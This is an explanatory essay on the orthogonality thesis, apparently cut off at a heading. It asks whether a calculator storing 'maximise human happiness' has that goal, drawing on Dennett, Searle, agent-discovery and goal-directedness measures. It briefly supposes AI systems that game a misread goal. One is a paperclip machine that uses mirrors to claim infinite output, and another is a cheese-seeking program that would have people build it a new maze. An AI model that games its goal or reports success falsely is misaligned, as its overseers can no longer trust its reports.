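# Whether a Simple, Fixed Goal Can Be Given to a System Too Weak to Understand or Pursue It

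## The orthogonality thesis and the pocket calculator

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Most of the debate about it concerns very intelligent machines, and whether a clever enough machine would work out the right morality for itself. But the thesis also covers very low levels of intelligence, which a pocket calculator can be used to test. Suppose a calculator has a little memory for text, and its owner types in "maximise human happiness". The calculator stores the words and can display them, but it can't tell a happy person from a miserable one, and it still returns 56 when its owner enters 7 × 8.

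One argument for the thesis works only if the calculator now has the goal of maximising human happiness, and one argument against it works only if the calculator does not. Both arguments depend on a few terms.

A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, not as a step towards something else. If a woman saves money to buy a house near her children, the savings are an intermediate goal and her children's company may be a final one. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, the deliberately narrow sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used in *The Superintelligent Will*. It implies neither wisdom nor consciousness. Bostrom borrowed an example from Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could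 still be a superb planner and therefore very intelligent in this sense.

A stored goal is a description of an outcome kept in a system's memory, whether or not it affects what the system does. A held goal guides the system's choice of actions. A stored goal becomes a held goal through functional integration, which connects it to the process that makes the system's decisions. Understanding a goal means being able to tell which outcomes satisfy it and to predict which actions lead to them. It is possible to have the first ability without the second, as many people can recognise a good novel but don't know how to write one. The calculator can't recognise happiness or predict which actions would lead to it.

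### Bostrom's thesis and its qualifications

Bostrom described intelligence and motivation as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with these axes, each point represents a logically possible agent with a particular level of intelligence and a final goal. He gave deliberately odd examples of such goals. An AI's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate the digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. He thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like these than one with human-like values.

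Bostrom attached some "weak constraints" to the thesis, and two of them concern weak systems. First, a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these take up a lot of storage. Second, for an agent to "have" a set of motivations (the quotation marks are his), the set may need to be functionally integrated with the agent's decision processes, which would demand processing power and perhaps intelligence. He also mentioned minds that can modify themselves, since an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, but this problem does not arise for a calculator.

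Bostrom put no figure on either constraint, hedged both with "might" and "may", and added that they should not obscure the main idea. That is reasonable in a paper about superintelligence, since a superintelligent machine is unlikely to run short of room for its goals. Whether the calculator can have a goal, however, depends mostly on these constraints. The sentence "maximise human happiness" is 24 characters long, so the memory constraint does not exclude it, provided that the sentence is the goal and not a label for something much longer. The integration constraint is harder to meet, because nothing connects the text memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

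Other writers state the thesis without qualifications. The philosopher Vincent Müller and his co-author, who examine the standard argument that AI threatens human survival, give its second premise as the claim that any level of intelligence can go along with any goal. Read literally, this includes calculators. Narrower versions cover only highly intelligent agents, so the calculator is not a counterexample to them. A commenter on the forum post *Orthogonality is expensive* recalled one such version, that for any goal, there could be an artificial general intelligence that tries to carry it out. This version requires only that one capable machine be possible for each goal, and it does not cover incapable machines.

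### Two arguments from the same calculator

Someone who wants to extend the thesis all the way down can reason like this:

1. The thesis covers every level of intelligence, including the lowest.
2. To give a system a goal, it is enough to put an encoding of the goal into the system's memory.
3. Some goals have very short encodings, and "maximise human happiness" is one of them.
4. A pocket calculator has room for an encoding that short.
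5. So even a pocket calculator can have the goal of maximising human happiness, along with any other goal that is as simple to encode.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, and something close to that premise is true of some machines. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* (2012) describes an agent with two separate parts: a utility function, which scores outcomes, and a module that works out which actions will raise the expected score. Armstrong wrote that for such a machine, the case for orthogonality is as simple as replacing one utility function with another. Storing a new utility function gives the machine a new goal because the module reads the function and acts on it. The calculator's text memory resembles the place where the function is stored, but the calculator has nothing like the module.

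A commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar complaint about arguments concerning very intelligent systems. The commenter accepted that the word "superintelligence" can be paired with words for any goal, but saw a problem when the claim is about a physical machine, whose parts have to work together.

The second argument starts from the same calculator and goes the other way:

1. The thesis covers every level of intelligence, including the lowest.
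2. A system has a goal only if it holds the goal, that is, only if the goal guides its choice of actions.
3. The sentence in the calculator's memory guides nothing that the calculator does.
4. No other system as weak as the calculator could hold the goal of maximising human happiness either.
5. So there is a level of intelligence that cannot go with this goal, and the thesis fails for weak systems.

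The third premise is easy to check. If the owner deletes the stored sentence, or replaces it with "minimise human happiness", which also has 24 characters, the calculator still gives the same answer to every sum. If storing a goal were the same as having it, the replacement would have reversed the calculator's final goal without changing any of its answers.

The essay *Artificial Addition* describes a different kind of calculator, in a world where nobody has a proper theory of arithmetic. Calculators there work from a giant table of sums, typed in by hand, for numbers from zero to one hundred. Many philosophers in that world argue that such a machine only simulates addition. Even if they are right, the table affects what the machine does, because the entry for seven plus six makes thirteen appear on the display. A machine might use a stored fact in this way without understanding it, but the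 sentence about happiness has no such role.

One could resist the second premise by treating the calculator's goal as real but dormant. A similar idea came up in the comments on *Superintelligence 9*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One participant suggested that an AI could be too stupid ever to trigger some of its values. Another replied that goals are not things a system stores and switches on or off. If the first participant is right, the calculator might have a goal that could only take effect in a better machine, whereas if the second is right, the calculator contains only text and has no goal yet. Which of them is right depends on what a goal is, and philosophers have several rival theories of that.

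The fourth premise is the one people are most likely to leave out, but the argument fails without it. Bostrom's thesis concerns possible agents. It does not imply that every actual machine has whatever goal its owner types in, so one calculator that lacks a goal is not a counterexample. To refute the thesis for very weak systems, a critic has to show that no possible system of the calculator's ability could hold the goal, however its designers wired it. The critic might say that a system guided by human happiness must at least detect some sign of happiness and connect that sign with its own actions, and that any machine able to do so is more capable than a calculator. This objection is somewhat plausible, but it needs an account of how much detection and prediction is enough, which the calculator example does not supply.

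A defender of the thesis could instead reject the first premise, which both arguments share. Bostrom's graph contains agents, and perhaps a calculator is not an agent. One participant in the reading group thought that having wants at all takes some intelligence, and that most people would confidently attribute goals only to animals with fairly substantial brains. Another objected that this clashes with defining intelligence as an agent's success in getting what it wants. Under that definition, something without wants has no place on the scale, even at the bottom. Excluding the calculator for this reason would protect the thesis from that counterexample, but the defender would then have to say what the least intelligent thing on the graph is, and whether it could have the goal of maximising human happiness.

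### The reply about understanding

People who reject the first argument often appeal to the more general principle that a complex goal can be given only to a system that can understand it. On this view, "maximise human happiness" looks simple because the phrase is short, and it can be short because its readers already know what humans are and roughly what makes them happy. The calculator's owner has typed in the phrase without supplying any of that knowledge.

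A commenter called Dmytry made a version of this point under Armstrong's forum post *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, using paperclips instead of happiness. If someone vaguely asks an AI to make paperclips, the AI has to understand human language and the person's intent to do what the person wants. Otherwise it might put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and announce that it has made infinitely many. In another comment, Dmytry argued that an AI that starts out stupid cannot start out with a goal that requires a highly accurate world model, an internal means of predicting the results of its actions. Dmytry's example of such a goal was making as many paperclips as possible, although Bostrom had listed it as a simple goal.

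The word "instil" in this principle runs together three separate claims, about having a goal, pursuing it well and how it gets into the system. Someone can accept any one of them and doubt the other two.

The claim about having a goal is that a system cannot hold a goal it does not understand. A participant in the reading group read Bostrom as allowing for something like this. An agent has to be able to model a goal to some degree to hold it, so its intelligence may limit how complex its goals can be. This limit does not prevent an intelligent agent from having simple goals. The participant remarked that a person can work out what a cow is trying to do and could pursue the same ends, given a mind built to want them. The researcher Jessica Taylor makes a milder suggestion, that sufficiently complex goals may only be well represented by sufficiently intelligent agents. The word "well" matters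 because a dim system might represent human happiness badly, and it is unclear whether it would then hold that goal in a crude form or hold a cruder goal. Of the three claims, the one about having a goal is the one that could contradict the thesis as Bostrom worded it, and he already concedes part of it in his remarks on memory and integration.

The claim about pursuit is that a system without understanding will pursue the goal badly. This is much easier to believe, and it is compatible with the thesis. A system with low intelligence and an ambitious goal should pursue it incompetently, just as a beginner at chess wants to win and loses. The difficulty comes when the incompetence is total. Another participant in the reading group asked how one could tell an agent that wants something and fails to get it from an agent that wants to avoid it. The chess beginner gives plenty of evidence that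 she wants to win, since she captures pieces when she sees the chance and defends her king, if clumsily, but the calculator gives none. Dmytry's machine with the mirrors falls somewhere between them, because what it did fits both a machine that wants paperclips and has miscounted and one that wants a high count and has fully succeeded.

The remaining claim is that no method will get a complex goal into a system that does not yet understand that goal. This claim concerns programming and training, and it could be true even if weak systems with complex goals are possible. Bostrom kept the two questions apart. He noted that the thesis makes most combinations of goal and intelligence logically possible, but this does not mean it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal.

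Simple goals can be hard to instil too. In a comment on the post *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a critic of the thesis gave the example of agents that learn the video game Minecraft by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. A computer can check whether a player has won with a one-line rule, but according to the critic, rewarding an agent only for winning fails in practice. An agent is much more likely to win if designers also reward steps along the way, such as exploring and gathering resources, even though its rewards then no longer match the goal exactly. Training with the single reward probably fails because an untrained agent almost never beats the game, so it almost never receives the reward meant to teach it.

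Wei Dai, another commenter under Armstrong's post, pointed out that different ways of building an AI restrict its possible motivations differently. A digital copy of a human brain would start with roughly human motives, so it seems impossible to make one that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. AIs produced by a genetic algorithm, which breeds programs by variation and selection, might have other restrictions. Dai thought that both the thesis and its denial assumed an answer to whether people can build general-purpose optimisers that accept a wide range of objectives, and that nobody could safely assume either answer yet. With such an optimiser, a programmer could write in the objective before the machine had learned anything about the world. It is a separate question whether the machine would hold that objective from the start or only once it had learned enough to use it.

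## What separates having a goal from storing one

A programmer can type an objective into an optimiser that has not yet learned anything, much as an owner can type a sentence into a calculator. Whether either machine then has a goal depends on what a goal is. Some philosophers define goals by their role in producing action. Others hold that a system has whatever goals best predict its behaviour. Sceptics hold that a machine's symbols mean something only to the people who use it, and therefore that no calculator or computer program has a goal of its own.

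Four cases help to compare these accounts. The first is the calculator with "maximise human happiness" in its text memory. The second is the same calculator doing addition, since somebody might think that its real goal is to show correct answers, whatever the text memory contains. The third is a thermostat, which compares the room's temperature with the setting on its dial and switches a heater on or off. The fourth is a traditional chess program, which lists the legal moves, looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best score.

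### Goals as dispositions to act

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave a compact version of the functional account in *Inquiry* (1984). To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Suppose a woman wants coffee, believes there is some in the kitchen and walks there. If her husband has finished it, she still wanted coffee, because the walk would have got her some if her belief had been true.

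In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), Michael Smith used similar dispositions to tell desires from beliefs. A person who sees frost inside the window tends to stop believing that the room is warm, but she tends to keep any desire for it to be warm, and that desire disposes her to light the fire.

The sentence in the calculator's memory has neither role. If the owner replaced it with "human happiness is at its maximum", which looks like a belief, the calculator would treat the new sentence no differently. It would not drop the new sentence on evidence that its owner was unhappy, and it never acted on the old one. Bostrom's suggestion that a goal may need to be functionally integrated with an agent's decision processes fits this account well.

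The calculator is disposed to show correct sums. It is less clear that this disposition amounts to a desire, because nothing in the calculator corresponds to a belief about how to show them. It has only one way to do this, and if part of the display burns out, its circuits send the same signals as before. Its disposition is more like a glass's disposition to break when dropped.

The thermostat comes slightly closer to having a goal. Its dial setting stays the same when the room gets cold, while its temperature reading changes, and the two together determine whether the heater comes on. The setting is a little like a desire and the reading a little like a belief. The division is clear in the chess program, where the record of the board and the rules corresponds to belief and the scoring of positions corresponds to desire. If a programmer reverses the scores so that lost positions count as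 good ones, the program still represents the rules as accurately as before, but it plays to lose.

The main objection to the functional account is that the definitions of belief and desire depend on each other. A thermostat that closes its switch in a cold room might want warmth and believe that the switch brings heat. It might equally want the room colder and believe that the switch runs a refrigerator. Both combinations of belief and desire fit everything the thermostat does. Likewise, one can say that the calculator wants to maximise human happiness and believes that showing correct sums is the only way to do it.

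Stalnaker replied by tying beliefs to their causes. A state counts as a belief that the room is cold only if cold rooms produce it when everything is working normally. This rules out the calculator's supposed belief about happiness, because its circuits respond to key presses and never to anyone's mood. It helps less with the thermostat, because the temperature reading does respond to temperature. But the thermostat has no state that depends on whether its switch is connected to a heater or a refrigerator. To say that it wants warmth, one has to look at how someone connected it or what its maker intended.

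The functional account also counts against the suggestion that the calculator's goal is real but dormant. A system could have a desire that it never gets a chance to act on, just as a glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile. But a heap of sand is not fragile merely because somebody could melt it into glass. Likewise, the calculator is not disposed to promote happiness merely because an engineer could build its memory into a better machine.

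### Goals as the best prediction

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary for expressing what we know about the machine's state. He applied this even to thermostats, which he said can have three beliefs: that the room is too hot, too cold or all right. *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), a blog series on his work, adds a single goal, that the room should be OK.

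McCarthy had practical reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines. Even a person who has a program's full text may be unable to observe its state at a given moment, and a complete simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly to be useful. "It wants the file closed" may then be the best way to state what the person knows. He also preferred to consider mental qualities one at a time, because anyone who starts with a definition of mind that includes most human qualities will conclude that no present machine has a mind and will learn nothing further about machines.

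In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this into a general theory. On one view of belief, whether a person has a certain belief is an objective internal fact that observers can only guess at, like whether she has a certain virus. On another, it is a matter of interpretation, more like whether she has style or talent. Dennett tried to keep something of both views. He argued that we can find out what a system believes and wants only by interpreting it, but that whether the interpretation predicts what the system will do is an objective fact.

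Dennett called this kind of interpretation the intentional stance. It means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. He called predicting a system from its physical make-up the physical stance, and predicting it from what it was designed to do the design stance.

One could easily apply the intentional stance to everything, for example by saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that keeping still will achieve this. Dennett excluded lecterns because the ascription gives people no predictive power they did not already have. The stored sentence is an even worse basis for prediction. Someone who thought the calculator was trying to maximise human happiness would not know what it would show for 7 × 8, and might expect it to overstate an unhappy owner's bank balance. The goal of showing correct answers does predict the display, but so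 does knowing that the thing is a working calculator. Ascribing this goal to the calculator is not false, but it adds very little.

Dennett thought that a simple thermostat has no real claim to beliefs about heat. The same control mechanism, with different attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its connections to the world are too limited to make its states about temperature in particular. He then imagined engineers giving the thermostat an eye to recognise shivering people, an ear to hear people tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. They also let it choose its fuel, find a cheap supplier and check the draught-proofing. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without alteration. Eventually, hardly any interpretation fits except the one on which its states are about heat and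 about this room.

Dennett saw no particular moment in this process at which a thermostat starts to have real beliefs. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post about his view, explains that he treated chess computers the same way. A player's best strategy against one is to assume that it has true beliefs about the game and wants to win. The post expresses some doubt about this and suggests that it may be more productive to think of the computer as something people designed to simulate a chess player. Thinking about the design might help a player who knows the program's habits, but in an unfamiliar position, predicting a move from the design would mean doing the program's calculations. It is much quicker to assume that the program wants to win and so will take an undefended queen.

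One objection is that usefulness depends on who is predicting. An engineer with a wiring diagram can predict what a thermostat will do without attributing wants to it. If a system has a goal only when someone finds it convenient to say so, a chess program could have a goal from its opponent's point of view but not from its programmer's. Dennett considered an extreme version of this, in which Martians can predict everything on Earth from the movements of particles and have never thought of people as wanting anything.

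He replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern, one that exists whether or not they notice it. In his story, a person overhears a man promise on the telephone to bring his boss home for dinner, and predicts that a car with two people in it will soon pull up at the house. A Martian could predict the same event by computing the path of every particle, but would find the person's prediction miraculous. The prediction comes true whichever road the driver takes and however often he stops at traffic lights, because he keeps adjusting to reach the same result.

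This reply may not cover thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter requirement, the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. They belong together because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. By contrast, one simple mechanism explains every time a thermostat closes its switch. Saying that the thermostat perceived the cold and wanted the room at 65 degrees therefore doesn't unite any behaviour that the mechanism hadn't already united.

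By this standard, the calculator does not want to show correct sums either, because its adding circuit explains all of them. The chess program is harder to classify. A single procedure produces all its moves, which looks like a unifying mechanical explanation, but that procedure includes a score for winning. An engineer who explained the moves by describing the procedure would therefore also be describing the goal.

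### Whether the symbols mean anything to the machine

John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) contains the best-known objection to all of this. Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who receives notes in Chinese and follows written rules for manipulating the characters to produce replies. The replies convince people outside that somebody in the room understands Chinese, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding, because a program, like the man, handles symbols only by their shape.

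Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Searle mocks the idea that a thermostat has beliefs. He said he admired McCarthy's courage in ascribing beliefs to almost any machine that can solve problems, and recalled asking him what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed three. In Searle's view, people talk as if adding machines and thermostats understood things because people make them for their own purposes, and this habit doesn't show that the machines understand anything. The sentence in the calculator means something to its owner, the digits to anyone who can read numbers, and the thermostat's dial to the family in the house. The chess program's scores count as scores only because a programmer meant them to, so none of the four cases involves a goal that belongs to the machine.

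Searle's critics replied that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. This did not satisfy many critics, because a system inside the man's head might understand something that he does not. The thermostat with an eye and an ear suggests a different objection, that a symbol can get its meaning from its connections to the world and not from anyone interpreting it.

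The orthogonality thesis does not depend much on who wins this dispute, because intelligence in Bostrom's sense implies nothing about consciousness. If Searle is right, a program can beat the world champion without really wanting to win. A defender of the thesis could restate it as a claim about systems that act as though they had goals. Searle's argument also does not support the view that the calculator is too weak to have a goal, because it applies equally to programs of every level of ability.

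A more recent critic of the thesis used semiotics, the theory of signs, to argue that level of ability does matter. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A final goal is an idea, the last step of a plan, and a computer has to represent it with symbols in its memory.
2. Symbols get their meaning from their differences from other symbols and their relations to them. If a system could not distinguish its goal from other states of the world, it would have no reason to act.
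3. To have a final goal, a system must therefore connect one set of signs with another.
4. A more intelligent system has more signs and more connections between them, which changes the meaning of the sign for its goal.
5. So the complexity of a system's goals rises with its intelligence, and the two cannot vary independently.

On this view, the thermostat has a final goal. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends with the heat and completes a circuit, and the critic took this to connect signs for temperature with instructions to the air conditioner. Devices that follow fixed instructions without feedback have no final goals, so the calculator seems to have none when it adds. The sentence stored in the calculator doesn't give it a final goal either, because the calculator doesn't connect the sentence with anything.

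The critic's main example was a program that learns to find yellow cheese in the mazes of a video game. When the cheese is white, the program may go to other yellow things instead. A superintelligent program with the same original goal would see that the game is a small part of a larger world, and might plan to have somebody build a new virtual maze with yellow cheese in it. The critic thought this program's goal had changed, since "cheese" now meant a kind of digital object. If that is right, a very intelligent system could not have a very simple goal.

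One reader replied that the critic was considering the question only from the machine's point of view. An observer can instead look from outside and work out which goal best explains the machine's behaviour. A chemist and a small child can both want a glass of water, though the chemist has a much richer idea of what water is. In the same way, a clever program and a dim one can both pursue the cheese. The reader admitted that any behaviour fits many possible goals, so the observer needs assumptions about what agents are like to choose among them. For example, the dim program may want to win the game, or only to get close to yellow pixels.

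The critic replied that the human point of view is just another set of associations at one moment in time. That seems true, but it gives the argument little support, because Bostrom's thesis concerns which outcomes a system pursues, and two systems can pursue the same outcome while representing it differently. Another reader added that new knowledge might change how the sign for a goal relates to other signs without changing the sign's meaning. However, an observer still has no basis for ascribing the goal of maximising happiness to the calculator that stores it as a sentence, because from any point of view that goal fails to predict what the calculator will show.

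### Changing the effects of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule, based on experiments, that an observer can use to ascribe goals to a system from outside. It defines a system as an agent if the system would change its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, when its actions came to have different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

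Their standard example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has had enough trials to learn about the change will start going left, and this is the evidence that it was after the cheese.

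The method can also separate final goals from intermediate ones. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese appear at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a way of reaching the cheese.

An experimenter could apply the test to the calculator as an adding device by crossing the wires to its display, so that the signal for a 7 lights up a 4. The calculator would keep sending the same signals and showing wrong answers. It also fails the test for the stored sentence, because it would do exactly what it did before if the experimenter changed what makes people happy or how they react to the display.

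By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold rooms. Its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about programs trained by reinforcement learning. Once training has stopped, the finished program usually does not adapt when its actions have new effects, but the training process would have produced a different program if the actions had had those effects during training.

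Whether a chess program counts as an agent depends on how it works. If a new rule made stalemate a win, a program that reads the rules from a file would choose different moves as soon as somebody edited the file, but a program with the old rule built into its code would need a programmer to rewrite it. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if somebody suitably informed them of the change. Their definition does not obviously settle whether editing the file counts as informing the chess program or as rebuilding part of it.

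### How much better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no question with a number. It starts from Dennett's idea that ascribing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour, and proposes a measure of how much it helps, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The calculation begins with a utility function, which gives a score to each outcome and represents the goal that an observer suspects. The observer then needs to know how a system with that goal would behave. Assuming perfect play would be unfair, since a clumsy system can have goals too. So for every level of success that is possible, the observer takes the most random behaviour that achieves that level on average, in order to assume as little as possible beyond the goal itself. This yields a whole range of models, from systems that act at random to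 systems that always do what is best. The observer picks whichever model best predicts the real system and compares it with random guessing:

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

Here m is one of the models, and m(d | s) is the probability it gives to decision d in situation s. There are n options, so a random guess gives each one a probability of 1/n. The Σ adds up the differences over all the system's decisions, and E averages over what the system actually does. With natural logarithms, the unit of the result is the nat. When there is only one decision, each model gives an option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). A β of zero means random choice, and a larger β means more reliable pursuit of the goal.

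MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model of the mouse assigns that direction a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for a random guess, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the maximum for a single choice between two options. A thermostat that reliably turns its heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one would also score 0.69 for each decision.

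Suppose the calculator works perfectly, its owner enters only sums with single-digit answers, and all ten answers come up equally often. If the goal is "show the correct digit", the best model gives that digit a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. A random guess gives it a probability of 1/10, whose logarithm is about −2.30. The score is 0 − (−2.30) = 2.30 nats, or log 10, the maximum for a choice among ten options.

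If the calculator is right only nine times in ten and its errors fall equally on the other digits, the best model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 and each wrong one a probability of 1/90. The score is then 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log (1/90) + log 10, or about 1.76. The same method gives the scores of some worse calculators:

| Calculator | Goal tested | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | Show the correct digit | 2.30 |
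| Correct nine times in ten | Show the correct digit | 1.76 |
| Correct half of the time | Show the correct digit | 0.51 |
| Always one too high, with 0 after 9 | Show the correct digit | 0.11 |
| Stuck on 8 | Show the correct digit | 0 |
| Stuck on 8 | Show an 8 | 2.30 |

The calculator that is always one too high scores slightly above zero because the measure also counts reliable failure. Missing the correct digit every time is slightly better evidence than chance performance that the device's output is related to the correct digit.

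If displaying the stored sentence "maximise human happiness" doesn't affect anybody's happiness, the system's score for that goal is exactly zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove this for any goal that a system's decisions cannot affect. Every way of behaving then achieves the goal equally well, so the only model left is the random one.

But a calculator's display probably does have some effect on happiness, because people like correct answers. Suppose that a correct digit makes the owner very slightly happier than any wrong digit, and that all wrong digits are equally annoying. Happiness then rises and falls with correctness, and the calculator's score for maximising it jumps from 0 to 2.30. The effect can be tiny because MacDermott and colleagues designed the measure so that multiplying all the utilities by the same number leaves the score unchanged. They did this because the scale of a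 utility function is usually arbitrary. The number can even be negative, so the calculator also scores 2.30 for minimising human happiness. They mention that one could add a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance, which would change the calculator's score for minimising happiness to −2.30.

The calculator gets the same scores with an empty text memory, so this result doesn't show that the stored sentence does anything. To find out whether it does, we have to vary it. MacDermott and colleagues note that some systems take an instruction as part of their input, and that we can fully appreciate how goal-directed these systems are only if we include the instruction among the things the goal is about. We can therefore have the memory contain "maximise human happiness" half of the time and "minimise human happiness" the other half, and define the goal as moving happiness in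 whichever direction the text specifies.

The calculator shows the correct digit under both "maximise" and "minimise". A model that favours the correct digit under "maximise" has to avoid it under "minimise", and it always loses more in the second case than it gains in the first. No model can do better than random guessing, so the score is exactly zero.

An engineer could improve on this by adding a small circuit that reads the first two letters of the stored text and, if they are "mi", replaces the correct digit with a random wrong one. The machine would then score 2.30 nats in the "maximise" cases and 0.11 in the "minimise" cases, an average of about 1.20. This connects the stored text to the machine's decisions, though very crudely, and leaves the machine hardly more capable than the original calculator. A critic of the orthogonality thesis who says that no system this weak could hold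 the goal has to explain why this one doesn't.

The critic can fairly reply that the machine has nothing that detects happiness, and that it scores well only because correct digits always please the owner in this example. If the owner is adding up her debts and would be happier with a mistake, the machine set to "maximise" will still show her the correct total. A test that included enough such cases would lower its score.

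### What the tests miss

A high score is much less impressive when the observer is free to choose the goal. The display stuck on 8 gets the maximum score for the goal of showing an 8, and any device that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for some goal about its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing goals about something beyond the system's own actions, and say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful. An observer can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a strongly goal-directed system by testing for the wrong goals.

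Scores are also hard to compare across devices. The working calculator scores 2.30 for one digit and the thermostat 0.69 for one decision, but the difference reflects how many options each has, not which has more of a goal. A chess program with thirty legal moves on each of forty turns would have a maximum score of 40 × log 30, or about 136 nats. It might score well below that, because many different moves win in an easy position, and knowing that the program aims to win then does little to predict which one it will play.

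Experiments by MacDermott and colleagues illustrate how an easier goal makes success weaker evidence of trying. They used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blew the system towards it. When only one square counted as the goal, the best policy scored 37.8, measured against the reward it was pursuing. When they extended the goal to two, three and four squares, the best policies scored only 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. When the researchers instead searched for whatever goal best predicted the behaviour, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policies kept heading for the nearest goal squares.

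MEG considers only what a system does in the situations it actually meets. If a pipe's width never changed, a rock blocking it would look as if it were trying to block it. The adaptation test avoids this mistake by changing the pipe. Its weakness is that somebody must first decide which features of the situation count as its fixed workings and which count as events within it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can draw the same mouse and cheese with or without this division, and that Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent in only one of the drawings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also applying MEG, their own measure, to changed situations, but leave that to future work.

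Neither test involves looking inside the device. This hardly matters for the calculator, because its wiring is easy to trace. Looking inside a neural network might reveal which outcomes the system is directed at. MacDermott and colleagues think this could give answers that hold up better in unfamiliar situations, though the techniques are at an early stage.

The calculator would score 2.30 nats for correct digits whether it had learned arithmetic by trial and error or an engineer had got the circuits right in advance, so the score can't distinguish adaptation by the device from adaptation by its maker. Kenton and colleagues do make this distinction, and conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Searle would presumably have agreed about the thermostat, and added that the goal belonged to its makers.

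If the makers count as part of the system, though, it matters who they are. The calculator's engineers wanted correct sums, and they would have designed different circuits if displays had worked differently. The owner may sincerely want to maximise human happiness, but she only typed a sentence, and nobody would have altered the machine in response to a discovery about what makes people happy. A manufacturer that tested many designs on its customers and kept the ones that made them happier would be adapting its calculators to human happiness, even if it left their text memories empty.

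## How complex a goal a weak system can hold

A manufacturer that keeps whichever calculators make its customers happier has to find out which customers are happy, by asking them or watching their faces. That is much harder than storing the words "maximise human happiness". People who call this goal simple are usually thinking of the words, while those who call it complex are thinking of the work of telling who is happy, or of making anyone happier.

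### Encoding, interpreter and search

The encoding of a goal is the text or code that a system stores. The interpreter, such as a program, a trained network or a human reader, uses the encoding to judge outcomes. The search is the process of finding actions whose outcomes the interpreter will score highly.

In symbols, let g be the encoding, I the interpreter and W the system's world model. W(π) is the outcome that the system predicts from a plan π, and I(g, W(π)) is the score of that outcome. A system pursuing the goal looks for

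the plan π that makes I(g, W(π)) as high as possible.

A goal can be easy in one of these respects and hard in another. A thief facing a safe with a six-digit lock can say what he wants in a few words and tell at once whether the door is open, but he may have to try a million combinations. A judge choosing between two novels for a prize has only two options, but she needs to know a lot about novels to compare them.

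Published measures of goal complexity often mix these things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat goal complexity as one of four properties that AI agents have to different degrees. They compare a complex goal to a large maze with many choices at each junction, and suggest the number of steps in a plan as a rough measure. By this measure, turning off a light is simple and finding a suitable life partner is complex. Their scale runs from agents with no goal, through agents that pursue a single goal fairly directly, to agents that can create their own goals and interpret vague ones.

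Most of this concerns search, so the same encoding can appear at several levels of the scale. Someone who bends a piece of wire into one paperclip has a minimally complex goal, whereas someone who sets up factories to make billions of them has a very complex one. A footnote in the paper mentions another measure, the length of the shortest description of a goal "and its achievement conditions". The conditions matter a lot here, because the 24 characters of "maximise human happiness" take up 192 bits in ASCII, at eight bits each, but don't specify when anyone would count as happy.

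### Kolmogorov complexity

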